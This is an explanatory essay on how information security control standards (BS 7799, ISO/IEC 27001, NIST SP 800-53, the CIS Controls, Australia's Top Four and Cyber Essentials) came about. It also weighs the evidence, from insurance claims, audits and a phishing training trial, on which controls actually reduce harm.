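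The scheme was also British, which was awkward when Britain was trying to persuade other countries to adopt the standard. One country that supported BS 7799 flatly refused to support c:cure. The official who took over the security policy group in late 1998 called the scheme "rather an absurd idea" and decided at his first meeting that it had to end. The steering committee closed it in October 2000, blaming low demand and confusion between the two kinds of certificate.

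Some companies used BS 7799 without certificates, so the failure of c:cure doesn't mean that companies ignored the standard. A security chief at a bank told the researchers that his company's contracts already required partners to match BS 7799 or something equivalent, and let the bank audit them. His partners therefore didn't need certificates. A count of certificates leaves out companies like these, though it is hard to say how many there were.

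Silva and colleagues think that c:cure failed because its sponsors couldn't force anyone to use it. They suggest that it would have spread if a law had required it for electronic trade. Three of the four had reached a related conclusion in *Circuits of power in creating de jure standards* (Backhouse, Hsu and Silva, 2006), an earlier study of how BS 7799 came about. In that account, outside events created a need for a standard, and government bodies and companies then formed alliances that gave it legitimacy. Success depended heavily on making certification unavoidable for the relevant companies.

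The government did not intend to require certification by law. In Hansard for 1 December 1998, the minister who had launched c:cure called the use of security standards "a commercial decision for businesses". A law would surely have produced more certificates, as the US policy on C2 produced more evaluated products. But it wouldn't have fixed the shortage of auditors, and companies would have had good reason to lobby for the law to accept the cheaper certificate too.

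### ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002

ISO had adopted only the first part of BS 7799, the code of practice, so for several years a company could be certified against the British standard but not the international one, ISO 17799. Some consultancies sold ISO 17799 certification anyway. According to CIO, they either altered the standard's wording or used BS 7799 instead.

ISO closed this gap in 2005 when it turned the second part into ISO/IEC 27001, which contains requirements an auditor can check. It also published the revised code of practice that year and renumbered it ISO/IEC 27002 in 2007.

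The two standards deal with the old argument about rules and risk by setting fixed rules for how an organisation manages security, but not for which controls it uses. To get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a company must assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them, compare its choices with a list at the back of the standard, and justify any listed control it leaves out. It can therefore omit a control and still pass. This suits a standard meant for every kind of organisation, but it also means two companies with the same certificate may have quite different protections.

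Companies that got certified often had marketing in mind. Shortly before ISO/IEC 27001 came out, Ezingeard and Birchall interviewed people at 18 UK companies, of which 16 had a BS 7799 certificate and two followed the standard without one. The sample was equivalent to about a fifth of the UK companies with a certificate. Ten of the 18 named competitive advantage as a main motive. At one company, employees had the certificate printed on their business cards. Only one company mentioned regulation. Another said most of its customers would have no idea what BS 7799 was.

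The sample was small, the researchers found some of the companies through their own contacts, and most sold computer services, so competitive advantage may have mattered less to other companies. Still, the interviews fit what the bank's security chief said about his contracts. Customers and partners seem to have done more than the British government to spread the standard.

### A US law and a catalog

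In the United States, the government did far more to make controls standard. In 2001 NIST turned its guide to good practice, which borrowed from the 1993 British code, into a questionnaire for federal agencies, SP 800-26. For each control, an agency recorded which of five levels it had reached, from having a written policy to making the control part of its daily routine. NIST also helped develop software for filling in the answers, ran classes on it, and handed out copies on CD.

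The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which became law at the end of 2002, gave this work legal force. It required every federal agency to have a security programme that included regular risk assessments, staff training, incident response plans, and tests of its controls at least once a year. It also made NIST responsible for developing the standards and guidelines for all federal systems except national security systems, such as those of the intelligence agencies.

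NIST published the first version of SP 800-53, *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems* (Ross, Katzke and colleagues, 2005), in February 2005, after receiving more than 1,200 comments on earlier drafts. An appendix to the 116-page document matched each new control to questions in SP 800-26. Within four months NIST had made more than 30 corrections to those matches, even though it had written both lists.

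In 2006, NIST published FIPS 200, a binding standard that set minimum requirements for agencies and made them follow the controls in SP 800-53. Keeping the detailed controls in a separate document let NIST revise them more easily as technology and attacks changed.

### How an agency chooses its controls

SP 800-53 combines rules and risk. Each baseline is a fixed list of controls, but an agency decides which one to start from by judging the possible harm. For example, an agency that keeps a database of complaints from the public, some of which contain medical details, would judge how much harm could result if the database were compromised, then start from the baseline for that level of harm.

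1. **Rate the possible harm.** The agency considers what would happen if the system lost its confidentiality, its integrity or its availability, and rates each as low (limited harm), moderate (serious harm) or high (severe or catastrophic harm). A leak of medical details could do serious harm, so confidentiality is moderate. The agency keeps the original letters and can use them to correct any altered records, so integrity is low. The staff could also work from the letters for a few days if the database went down, so availability is low too.

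2. **Take the highest rating.** In the notation of NIST's *Selecting security control baselines*, the result is {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, low), (availability, low)}. NIST calls the highest of the three ratings the "high water mark". Here it is moderate, so the whole system counts as moderate.

3. **Start from the matching baseline.** The agency takes the moderate baseline, which includes controls that the low one doesn't. One of them is AC-6, least privilege. A clerk who handles complaints about parking shouldn't be able to open the medical ones.

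4. **Tailor the baseline.** The agency fills in the blanks. It can drop the controls on wireless networks if it has none, and it can add controls if it faces some unusual threat.

Taking the highest rating is cautious, because averaging the ratings could let two lows hide the serious harm a leak would do. Three ratings with three possible values give 27 combinations. One of these (low, low, low) leads to the low baseline, seven lead to the moderate baseline, and 19 lead to the high one, since a single high rating is enough to put a system there. Real systems aren't spread evenly over the combinations.

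The rule can also require controls that a system doesn't need. The moderate baseline includes CP-7, which requires a second site where the system can run if the first fails. The staff can manage without the complaints database for days, so it doesn't need a second site. NIST's tailoring rules let the agency drop or weaken a control that serves only availability, if doing so doesn't make a leak more likely.

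After the agency has put its controls in place and had them assessed, a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system operate. NIST described this step in a companion guide in 2004. Having to make this decision gives one named person a reason to read the assessment, whereas a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate relies on an outside auditor.

The procedure also avoids the worst problem of the 1979 method, which was the lack of data on how often failures happen. To choose a baseline, an agency has to judge how bad a failure would be, but it doesn't have to estimate how often one will happen. The ratings are still a matter of judgement, and an agency short of money has an obvious reason to rate its systems low.

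### One catalog for the whole government

FISMA's exception for national security systems left the government with separate sets of security rules. In 2009 NIST set up a joint task force with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to produce a single framework. The task force worked on the fourth revision of SP 800-53, which came out in 2013 and which NIST described as the most comprehensive update since 2005. Its topics included mobile devices and cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet), and it promoted overlays for uses as different as space operations and health care.

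The fifth revision, in 2020, was meant for any organisation, not only federal agencies. NIST rewrote the controls to describe a result without specifying whether the system or the organisation has to achieve it. It also merged the privacy controls into the main catalog and added a new family for supply chains. For the baselines, NIST (2020) drew partly on a joint review by federal agencies in 2017.

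Civil, defence and intelligence agencies now share a catalog, but they don't all select controls from it the same way. NIST notes that a minimum set is mandatory for ordinary federal systems, while national security systems have separate guidance on selection.

NIST says that state governments, companies and universities have adopted SP 800-53 too, and that organisations with a different approach to risk often still use it as a catalog. NIST attributes this to the catalog's breadth, the many people who have reviewed it, and its free availability. It also reports about 400,000 downloads a year, though that figure doesn't show how many readers apply the controls.

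## What evidence and pressure settled which controls mattered most?

For its first four years, SP 800-53 gave federal agencies a long list of controls with no advice on which to implement first. John Gilligan, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, complained about this at a congressional hearing in March 2010, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *Federal Information Security* (2011). He said the White House budget office had told agencies to implement the entire catalog of more than 300 controls, which no agency of any size could do. The baselines should have spared agencies much of that work, but an agency with money for only five new controls still had no guidance on which to choose.

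Agencies also spent heavily to prove they complied. The government's chief information officer told the hearing that the State Department alone had spent $133 million on compliance paperwork in six years. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, thought agencies chose badly because they lacked information. In February 2009 he told reporters, including Miller of Federal News Radio, that without data on attacks, agencies didn't know which controls were most important. Much of that data belonged to intelligence agencies, which tested government networks by breaking into them and cleaned up after real intruders.

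### From attacks to a short list

Gilligan had learned this in the early 2000s, when the National Security Agency (NSA) tried every year to break into the armed forces' networks. In Nextgov's *Misconfigured software poses significant security challenges* (2011), he recalls that the testers got into every service's networks, in either 30 or 45 seconds. After the second round, he asked the lead analyst what to fix. The analyst named misconfigured software (programs with unsafe settings), which accounted for about 80% of what the NSA saw attackers exploit. For someone with a limited budget, knowing this was more useful than having a longer list of controls.

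Two other NSA estimates are also about 80%, but they measure different things. At the 2010 hearing, Gilligan cited the agency's assessment that relatively unsophisticated attackers were behind roughly 80% of attacks. In Datamation's *U.S. Gov Can Stop Only 80% of Cyber Attacks*, an NSA official estimates that a well-configured and well-monitored system should withstand about 80% of commonly known attacks. None of the three figures confirms the others, because unsophisticated attackers don't always rely on bad settings and commonly known attacks don't include new ones.

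Tony Sager, who led the NSA's work on finding security flaws, noticed that his staff kept finding the same problems everywhere. By the mid-2000s there was plenty of good public guidance, but Sager recalls in *What's in a Name?* that the question he heard most was "what do I do first?" He called a meeting to answer it, which led to a two-page letter to friends in the government. The letter grew into a volunteer project led by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

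The project began in 2008 as a response to data breaches at defence contractors, according to Route Fifty's *Agreement reached on security controls for IT systems*. Its members soon extended it to government systems, because the attacks were much the same. They started from the most common patterns of attack and looked for controls that would stop them. The NSA's attack teams took part, as did the Department of Homeland Security, national laboratories and private firms that investigate break-ins.

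In February 2009 the group published 20 controls as the Consensus Audit Guidelines. They included an inventory of every device on the network, secure settings, limits on administrator privileges, and backups. Software could check 15 of the 20 automatically. SANS later managed the list before it moved to the Center for Internet Security, which now publishes it as the CIS Controls.

Most of these measures were already in SP 800-53, so the group's contribution was mainly to prioritize them over the rest. NIST reviewed the draft, and Gilligan said the draft had influenced parts of the catalog's next revision. That revision, in August 2009, added codes suggesting which controls to implement first.

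The short list had critics. Ron Ross, who led NIST's work on the catalog, warned in Route Fifty's *CAG plays complementary role on security* (2009) that managers who concentrated on a few threats and controls could miss fundamental weaknesses. In *Consensus Audit Guidelines Are Still Controls*, Bejtlich (2009) agreed that organisations should implement the 20 controls, but argued that they couldn't learn "the score of the game" from a list of controls, however short. For that, someone would have to assess how well the defences held up in the field.

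Bejtlich's objection still applied four years later. The 2013 edition, the SANS Institute's *Critical Controls for Effective Cyber Defense*, promised "proof" that each control blocked known attacks. For the device inventory, the proof is an account of how attackers take advantage when a company doesn't have one. The company connects a new machine one evening, planning to install the updates in the morning, and attackers scanning the internet find it overnight. The account is plausible, but it doesn't show how many break-ins an inventory prevents.

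### Australia's top four

Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Defence Signals Directorate, ranked 35 measures by overall effectiveness in *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2010). It said that at least 70% of the targeted intrusions it had responded to in 2009 "could have been prevented" by the first four measures.

The revised Defence Signals Directorate's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2011) listed the top four as:

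1. Update applications such as PDF readers, within two days for serious flaws.
2. Update the operating system just as quickly.
3. Minimise the number of users with administrator privileges.
4. Allow only approved programs to run, which specialists call application whitelisting.

The directorate repeated the 70% figure for 2009 and added that the same package would have prevented at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to in 2010. It also rated each measure for cost and user resistance. Antivirus software came 21st, though most people would probably have put it near the top. Recording all network traffic, which helps staff analyse an intrusion afterwards, came last, and the directorate rated its effectiveness as minimal.

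The directorate based its ranking on reported incidents and its own tests of government networks, which is better evidence than most lists had. But neither edition gives the number of intrusions behind the percentages or explains how analysts decided that a measure would have stopped an intrusion. The sample may have been large in later years, since the Defence Signals Directorate's *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012) reports that the agency's operations centre had responded to thousands of intrusions since early 2010.

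Even a careful count could have overstated how many intrusions the measures would prevent, because a blocked attacker can try another method. Suppose analysts review 200 intrusions and decide that the four measures would have blocked the method used in 170 of them, or 85%. If half of those 170 attackers would have switched methods and got in anyway, the measures would have prevented only 85 intrusions, or 42.5%. Intruders who want a particular ministry's files have a strong reason to try again. The directorate also saw only the intrusions it responded to, so its percentage couldn't show how often organisations with all four measures stayed safe.

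The claim changed as people repeated it. The Defence Signals Directorate (2012) said that at least 85% of the intrusions in 2011 involved "unsophisticated techniques" that the top four would have mitigated. The Australian Signals Directorate (2014), as the agency was by then called, made a similar claim about the intrusions it "responds to", without giving a year. iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies* gives the figure as a share of the techniques used in intrusions, which is a different measure because one technique might account for a hundred intrusions.

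The Australian and American lists agreed closely. The 2013 edition of the 20 controls picked out a "First Five". Four of these were the Australian top four, including the two-day limit for updates, and the fifth was secure standard settings. The two lists were not independent, since SANS names the Australian directorate among the contributors to its list. The two groups had probably also seen many of the same kinds of attack.

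### What did the State Department's score count?

The State Department, the first agency to test the American guidelines, seemed to have the missing evidence that the controls worked. Its chief information security officer, John Streufert, told a hearing that measured risk on the department's main unclassified network had fallen by nearly 90% at overseas sites and 89% at domestic ones in the year to July 2009 (Streufert, 2010, *Federal Information Security*). Gilligan cited the department's progress at the same hearing and said the 20 controls had "proven to dramatically improve" the ability of systems to withstand attacks.

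The department measured risk by giving penalty points to its computers. Software scanned each machine for problems, added up the points and adjusted the total so that small and large sites could be compared fairly. Each site then got a grade from A to F. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in *Information Security* (GAO, 2011) and found ten kinds of penalty in use in August 2010. These are five of them:

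| Problem on a computer | Points |
|---|---|
| A known flaw | Up to 10, depending on severity |
| A missing update | 3 to 10, depending on severity |
| An out-of-date antivirus file | 6 a day, after six days' grace |
| A standard program that is missing or the wrong version | 5 |
| No scan for flaws in 15 days | 5, plus 1 for each further week |

A laptop that lacks a critical update (10 points) and a standard program (5), and has collected three days of antivirus penalties (18), would score 33. If a technician installs the update and refreshes the antivirus file, the score falls by 85%, to the 5 points for the missing program. The laptop is safer, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone attacked it before or after the repair. The antivirus fix also lowers the score more than the critical update does, regardless of which weakness an attacker was more likely to exploit.

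GAO found that the department couldn't show how much it had considered the likelihood or impact of an attack when it set the points. The score covered only Windows computers, so it left out about 5,000 routers and switches, and safeguards such as locked doors and staff vetting.

A site's score could also fall without any repairs. Managers sometimes adjusted scores for fairness, or moved points to another office when local staff couldn't fix the problem. Scans also missed many machines. Only 7% of the 120 weekly scans GAO reviewed at 15 sites in the summer of 2010 had checked every Windows computer at the site. When a machine's results became too old to use, the system deleted them and added points for missing scans, starting at 5. A machine with several serious flaws could therefore score better if nobody scanned it.

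GAO's figures come from a year after the fall in the score, so they don't show how much of that fall was real. Streufert's own testimony gives a more direct reason not to treat the score as a count of break-ins. He told Congress that since 2008, security-related tickets had more than doubled and attacks with malicious code had risen by 47%. The score and the number of incidents could therefore move in opposite directions. This doesn't mean the programme failed, because attackers may have become busier and staff may have become better at noticing attacks.

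The result is also weak evidence for the 20 controls in particular. The scoring year began in July 2008, about seven months before the group published its list. Streufert said the programme had by then implemented only the controls that software could check and still concentrated on servers and personal computers.

Later accounts dropped most of these qualifications. Government Executive's *Chief of the Year* (2010) correctly described the overseas result as a 90% cut in "security risk points". But Route Fifty (2009) reported a 90% fall in the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, and the chairwoman of the 2010 hearing said the department had reduced its "risk exposure" by nearly 90%.

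The score does seem to have succeeded in getting people to fix things, though. When one much-publicised attack required an urgent repair, the department penalised sites 40 points for each week's delay, then raised the penalty to 80, 120 and eventually 320. Sites that ignored the repair slid towards an F, and the ambassador received the report. In GAO's survey of 40 department officials, 24 found the letter grades very or moderately helpful for setting priorities. GAO concluded that the system had improved security. In Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011), the department's chief financial officer defended the system's limits, replying that covering every area of security was "impossible and impracticable". That is a fair defence of the tool, but it does not justify the claims other people made for it.

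Researchers later looked for better evidence by comparing organisations' controls with their losses. By then, laws and contracts had made many of the controls compulsory.

### Who could punish whom?

Five pressures did most of this work in the US and the UK:

| Pressure | Date | Who could punish whom | What they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA | Law from December 2002 | Congress could embarrass federal agencies, and the White House could use their budgets | Agencies' reports, security paperwork and audits |
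| Breach-notification laws | California from July 2003; every US state by 2018 | Customers or state officials could take companies to court, depending on the state | Whether the company had told the people affected |
| Payment-card contracts (PCI DSS) | December 2004 | Card companies could fine a shop's bank, which could pass on the fine or stop the shop from taking cards | Twelve requirements, through outside assessors at the largest merchants and questionnaires at most others |
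| UK government purchasing (Cyber Essentials) | June 2014; compulsory for some contracts from that October | Government buyers could reject a supplier | Five controls, through a questionnaire or, at the higher level, a technical test |
| Insurers' questionnaires | From the late 1990s; much stricter from about 2020 | Insurers could refuse cover, charge more or contest a claim | The customer's answers, sometimes with a scan from outside |

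FISMA had the clearest legal force but weak penalties. FedTech's *Security Takes Offensive* reports that a House subcommittee gave the government a D for its security in 2003, based on the agencies' own evaluations. The Department of Homeland Security got an F. At the 2010 hearing, Christopher Fountain, who ran a company that sold security services to agencies, said the law lacked "real teeth" because agencies faced no serious consequences for ignoring it. The chairwoman complained that the White House hadn't used its power over budgets, and that 23 of 24 large agencies still had weaknesses in their security programmes.

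Breach laws made failures public and expensive, but mostly didn't require specific controls. California's law applied to unencrypted personal data, so a company that lost an encrypted laptop usually didn't have to notify anyone. That gave every company with Californian customers a reason to encrypt its laptops, even though the law didn't require it. The breach notices also gave researchers some of their first public data on breaches.

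The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, was much more prescriptive. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies agreed on it to protect card numbers, and its requirements included firewalls, security updates, antivirus software and restricted access. A shop could avoid the rules by not taking cards, but few could afford to do that.

Companies that passed their assessment could still be breached. Heartland, a large US payment processor, passed in 2008 and announced in January 2009 that intruders had stolen card data from its network. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies. If investigators can nearly always find a missed requirement after a breach, they can always blame noncompliance rather than the standard, and nobody learns much about whether the requirements work.

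Cyber Essentials required far less, with only five controls: firewalls, secure settings, access control, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. The British government had declined to put the 1993 code of practice into its contracts, but from October 2014 it required the new certificate from suppliers that handled certain sensitive or personal information. The short list helped because a small supplier could complete the basic questionnaire without months of help from a consultant.

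Insurers had the best reason to care whether controls reduced losses, since they paid for the losses, but for years they competed for customers with fairly light questionnaires. A wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, made them stricter from about 2020. Many began to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy, alleging that the manufacturer had wrongly said it used this control throughout its systems. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. The Australian directorate had ranked multi-factor authentication only 16th in 2011, so priorities had changed a good deal in a decade.

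Knowledge of attacks decided the order of the controls but had less influence on their content. PCI DSS already required updates and restricted access in 2004, and SP 800-53 covered both in 2005. The NSA and its Australian counterpart moved such measures to the top because they kept seeing intruders exploit systems that lacked them.

Whether an organisation had to adopt controls depended mostly on who controlled something it couldn't do without. For US agencies that was Congress, though it rarely used its power. For private companies, the card contracts probably mattered most, because they reached shops in many countries and came with a yearly check. Australia came closest to basing its requirements on evidence. Its directorate ranked controls using real incidents, and the government then made the top four compulsory for its agencies.

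## Do the agreed controls work?

Security specialists agree that the standard controls work, but not on which of them work best. For *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (2021), Axon, Erola and colleagues asked 30 practitioners about the 20 controls on the American short list. For each control, a majority rated it effective or very effective. But when they could each name up to three controls as the most effective, none got more than seven votes.

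Insurance claims and other records of real attacks now give a better idea of which controls matter. The evidence is strongest for closing off unneeded ways into a network and for installing updates quickly. It is weaker for most other controls, partly because researchers have run few experiments. They have closely examined two popular measures, phishing training and forced password changes, and found that both do much less than people had assumed.

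### Ranking the controls

In 2021 Daniel Woods and a colleague reviewed the academic research and concluded that it couldn't yet show which security measures reduce harm. Academics had to rely on the limited number of incidents that become public. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, added reports from insurers, brokers and security companies, which had private data on incidents and losses. They accepted a study only if:

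- its data came from real systems exposed to real attackers;
- it tested security controls, procedures or technologies;
- it measured an outcome that mattered to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim.

These rules excluded, for example, tests of whether an antivirus program detects a particular virus. Woods and Seymour also discarded studies from before 2017, because attacks had changed so much since then. That left 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, with a total of 128 variables. One study might count insurance claims and another infected computers, so averaging the results would have made little sense. Woods and Seymour instead grouped similar variables and looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

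Attack surface came first. It is everything an intruder could use to try to get in, such as a forgotten web server or a remote-login service that anyone on the internet can reach. Firms can reduce their attack surface by "hardening" their systems, such as by changing unsafe default settings and turning off services they don't need.

But part of a company's attack surface comes from the size of its business. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in network abuse. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A hosting company can turn off unneeded services, but getting much smaller would mean losing customers.

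The speed of patching (installing security updates) came second. Figures from Coalition, a cyber insurer, show that customers with even one unpatched critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. This fits the Australian list, which had ranked updates first and second more than a decade earlier.

Woods and Seymour concluded that how a firm carries out a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. In one set of ransomware cases, for example, victims with backups were about as likely to pay the ransom as victims without them. But victims able to recover paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for those that weren't. A firm that has never tried to restore its backups may not know whether it could recover.

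Researchers at Indiana University wanted a short list of safeguards for local governments. In CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, they explain that they looked for systematic studies with methods they could trust and found only three, one of them from CIS, which publishes the list they were trying to shorten. They gave each safeguard on the CIS list a point for every study that supported it, and the twelve with the most points made the short list. Three of the twelve concern multi-factor authentication, and none concerns installing updates for ordinary software.

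### How to read an insurer's ratio

Some of the most striking figures in the review come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a report by an insurance broker. The broker matched firms' yes-or-no answers about their security with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the share of "no" firms that had a claim by the share of "yes" firms that had one. Here is how that works with 1,000 invented firms:

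| | Firms | Firms with a claim | Share with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the control | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| With the control | 960 | 43 | 4.5% |

Dividing 10/40 by 43/960 gives 5.58, so a firm without the control was 5.58 times as likely to have a claim. Marsh McLennan reports this ratio for hardening, 2.92 for managing administrator privileges on staff computers (a form of least privilege), and 1.44 for multi-factor authentication. A ratio of 1 would mean that firms with and without the control had claims equally often.

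The invented table has only 40 firms without the control because 96% of the firms in the real data said they had the hardening tools. The ratio therefore depends heavily on a few firms. If three of the ten unlucky firms in the table had escaped, the ratio would fall from 5.58 to 3.9. Industry reports don't always give their sample sizes, so readers often can't tell how much of such a figure is due to chance.

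An even bigger sample wouldn't remove the problem of confounding, which arises when firms with a control also differ in other ways that affect their losses. Suppose that half of 1,000 firms are careful and half are careless. Each year 2% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones have a claim. A new control makes no difference to these rates, but careful firms are much more likely to buy it:

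| | With the useless control | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 450 firms, 9 claims | 50 firms, 1 claim |
| Careless firms | 100 firms, 10 claims | 400 firms, 40 claims |
| All firms | 550 firms, 19 claims (3.5%) | 450 firms, 41 claims (9.1%) |

The useless control has a ratio of 2.6, close to the 2.92 for managing administrator privileges, so an analyst who didn't know which firms were careful would probably recommend it.

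Confounding can also hide a benefit. Financial firms invest heavily in good controls but suffer many attacks because criminals are more interested in them. Researchers usually deal with confounding by assigning the control at random, but none of the 18 studies did this for whole organisations. Woods and Seymour still trust the results for hardening and patching, because several studies agree and there are good technical reasons to expect both to work.

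### Who supplied the data?

Firms filled in Marsh McLennan's questionnaires themselves, and a firm that wants insurance has a reason to answer "yes". If a firm falsely says it has a control and later makes a claim, the control looks less effective than it is. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says that insurers haven't used the claims process to hold customers to their answers because they fear losing market share or losing in court. The Travelers suit over multi-factor authentication was an exception.

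Some studies scan firms' networks from outside instead of using questionnaires. This avoids errors in firms' answers but covers only the systems that face the internet. Researchers have therefore learned most about the controls that are easiest to observe, and a lack of evidence for the others doesn't mean that they fail.

Woods and Seymour also have ties to the insurance industry. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' research body, lists both under Coalition. Woods's author profile at Lawfare describes him as a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh and a researcher at Coalition. Posts on Coalition's website show that Seymour had joined the company by August 2023, when the journal received their paper. The published article says they reported no potential conflict of interest.

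This has little effect on the top two places in the ranking, which rest mainly on other companies' data and academic work. It matters more for the finding that firms with certain brands of remote-access software had more claims or ransomware attacks, because Coalition was one of only two sources for it. Woods and Seymour also argue that the industry's figures favour chores such as patching over products a company could sell. A biased industry would more likely have favoured the products.

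According to TechIntelPro, a later Marsh McLennan report using insurance data found that phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication made a breach 9% less likely than standard forms did. But in May 2026 FDD wrote that controls with empirical backing "remain few and far between".

### Why did multi-factor authentication score so badly?

Meyer and colleagues studied Microsoft accounts in 2023 and found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99%. That would be a ratio of 100 on Marsh McLennan's scale, but the broker's figure was 1.44, which Woods and Seymour report was the lowest of eleven controls.

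Multi-factor authentication came last among the controls Marsh McLennan reported, but others may have scored lower. The broker published the ten questions with the highest scores, then discussed multi-factor authentication separately to explain why it wasn't among them. It also asked about replacing outdated software, for example, and no question on that subject made the top ten.

The gap between 100 and 1.44 still needs explaining. One likely reason is that Microsoft counted accounts while Marsh McLennan counted firms, and an intruder may need only one account to get into a firm. Suppose a firm has 200 accounts, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in every year. Multi-factor authentication cuts that chance by 99%, to 0.01%. If break-ins at different accounts are independent, the firm's risk is:

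| Accounts with multi-factor authentication | Chance of at least one break-in during the year |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 180 of 200 | 20% |
| All 200 | 2% |

A firm that leaves a tenth of its accounts uncovered has about ten times the risk it would have with full coverage. The uncovered accounts could easily be old, forgotten ones.

Marsh McLennan's breakdown also suggests that partial coverage has little effect. Requiring multi-factor authentication for all remote logins scored 1.25, for administrator accounts 0.85, and for the most sensitive data and systems 0.84. Taken literally, a score below 1 means that firms with the control had more claims, though the broker treats such scores as showing no discernible effect. Only firms that did all three reached 1.44.

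Intruders can also bypass the login page, for instance by exploiting software that the firm hasn't updated. And the criminals who target a large broker's customers may be more determined than those who target the average account holder. In a study of Google accounts, confirming a login on the user's own device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones.

Confounding probably doesn't explain this result. Ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom less often than those without it (69% against 81%), even though a second login step doesn't help restore files. This suggests that firms with multi-factor authentication are better run in general, which should have made it look more effective than it is.

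### Which flaws should a firm patch?

Although patching came second, Woods and Seymour don't want governments to require firms to install every update within a set number of days. Attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws, so if a firm fixed 1,000 flaws in order of discovery, about 950 of them would be flaws that attackers never use. A rule limited to severe flaws would also waste effort, because the usual measure of severity was unreliable. Woods and Seymour prefer public information that helps firms choose which flaws to fix, such as the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers have already used.

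### Does Cyber Essentials stop 99% of attacks?

Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, tested the five controls in the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme. They took a random sample of 200 from the 10,488 software flaws recorded in the two years before 2015. They then studied the networks of four small or medium-sized firms, including a web developer and a hotel business, and found that 137 of the flaws affected at least one firm. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would have dealt with each flaw:

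| Result | Flaws | Share of the 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

The scheme therefore at least partly mitigated 98.5% of the relevant flaws, but it wouldn't necessarily stop 98.5% of attacks. For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated flaws, the firm would have had to wait for the software or hardware maker to release an update. The researchers also assumed that firms would follow the rules almost perfectly and install updates on time, but many don't.

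The random sample is another problem, because attackers don't choose flaws at random. If they concentrate on the few that the controls miss, the scheme could block nearly every flaw on the list and still let in many intruders. Such and colleagues considered only remote attacks with widely available tools, so they left out dishonest employees, targeted attacks and emails that trick staff. The four firms were real, not hypothetical as Woods and Seymour describe them, but nobody observed how the controls held up against an attacker.

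The government, which had paid for the test, later made the result sound stronger. The summary of the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology department (DSIT) commissioned, says that the controls mitigated 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities, without separating full from partial mitigation. Further on, it says the controls "stop up to 99%" of them.

The department's evaluation also cites insurance data from 2022 showing that organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. A UK government press release from February 2026, *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, put the figure for the previous year at 92% and added "proving it works", but gave no method. Certified firms may simply be more careful, as the 2024 evaluation acknowledges, and the invented example of the useless control shows how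 misleading such a comparison can be. Holding the same policy makes the firms a little more alike, but not in how carefully they run their computers.

Certified organisations have also suffered high-profile break-ins, according to *Mind the security gap*, an academic study of the scheme. To see where the controls fall short, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, reconstructed 45 real breaches from a security company's incident reports. They diagrammed the steps in each attack and marked where a control could have stopped it.

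The five controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the start. Once intruders were further inside, firms often needed additional measures, such as backups and monitoring. Patching mattered less than in earlier tests. These findings are judgements made in hindsight, like the Australian directorate's percentages, and the reports covered only attacks that had got through.

### A randomised trial of phishing training

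Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In Marsh McLennan's data, firms that didn't run such exercises at least once a year were 1.76 times as likely to have a claim as firms that did.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) has much better evidence on whether the lessons help. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital organisation in California, randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to five groups. Over eight months in 2023, it sent each person one fake phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. Employees in four of the groups saw some form of lesson if they clicked, while those in the fifth saw only an error page.

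The lessons reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, so trained employees were 9.5% less likely to fail. If everyone at the organisation had received the same email, that reduction would have meant about 330 fewer clicks. But about 27% of trained employees clicked on a fake message about the dress code, a rate that would mean more than 5,000 clicks across the organisation.

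The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. In the untrained group, 1.6% fell for a message about resetting an Outlook password and 31% fell for one about holiday policy. Without an untrained group for comparison, a company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June could easily conclude that its training had been very effective.

Ho and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small effect. In a typical exercise only about 10% of employees clicked, so the rest got no lesson. Those who did get one rarely paid attention. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

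The organisation also required a separate security course every year. Employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it long before.

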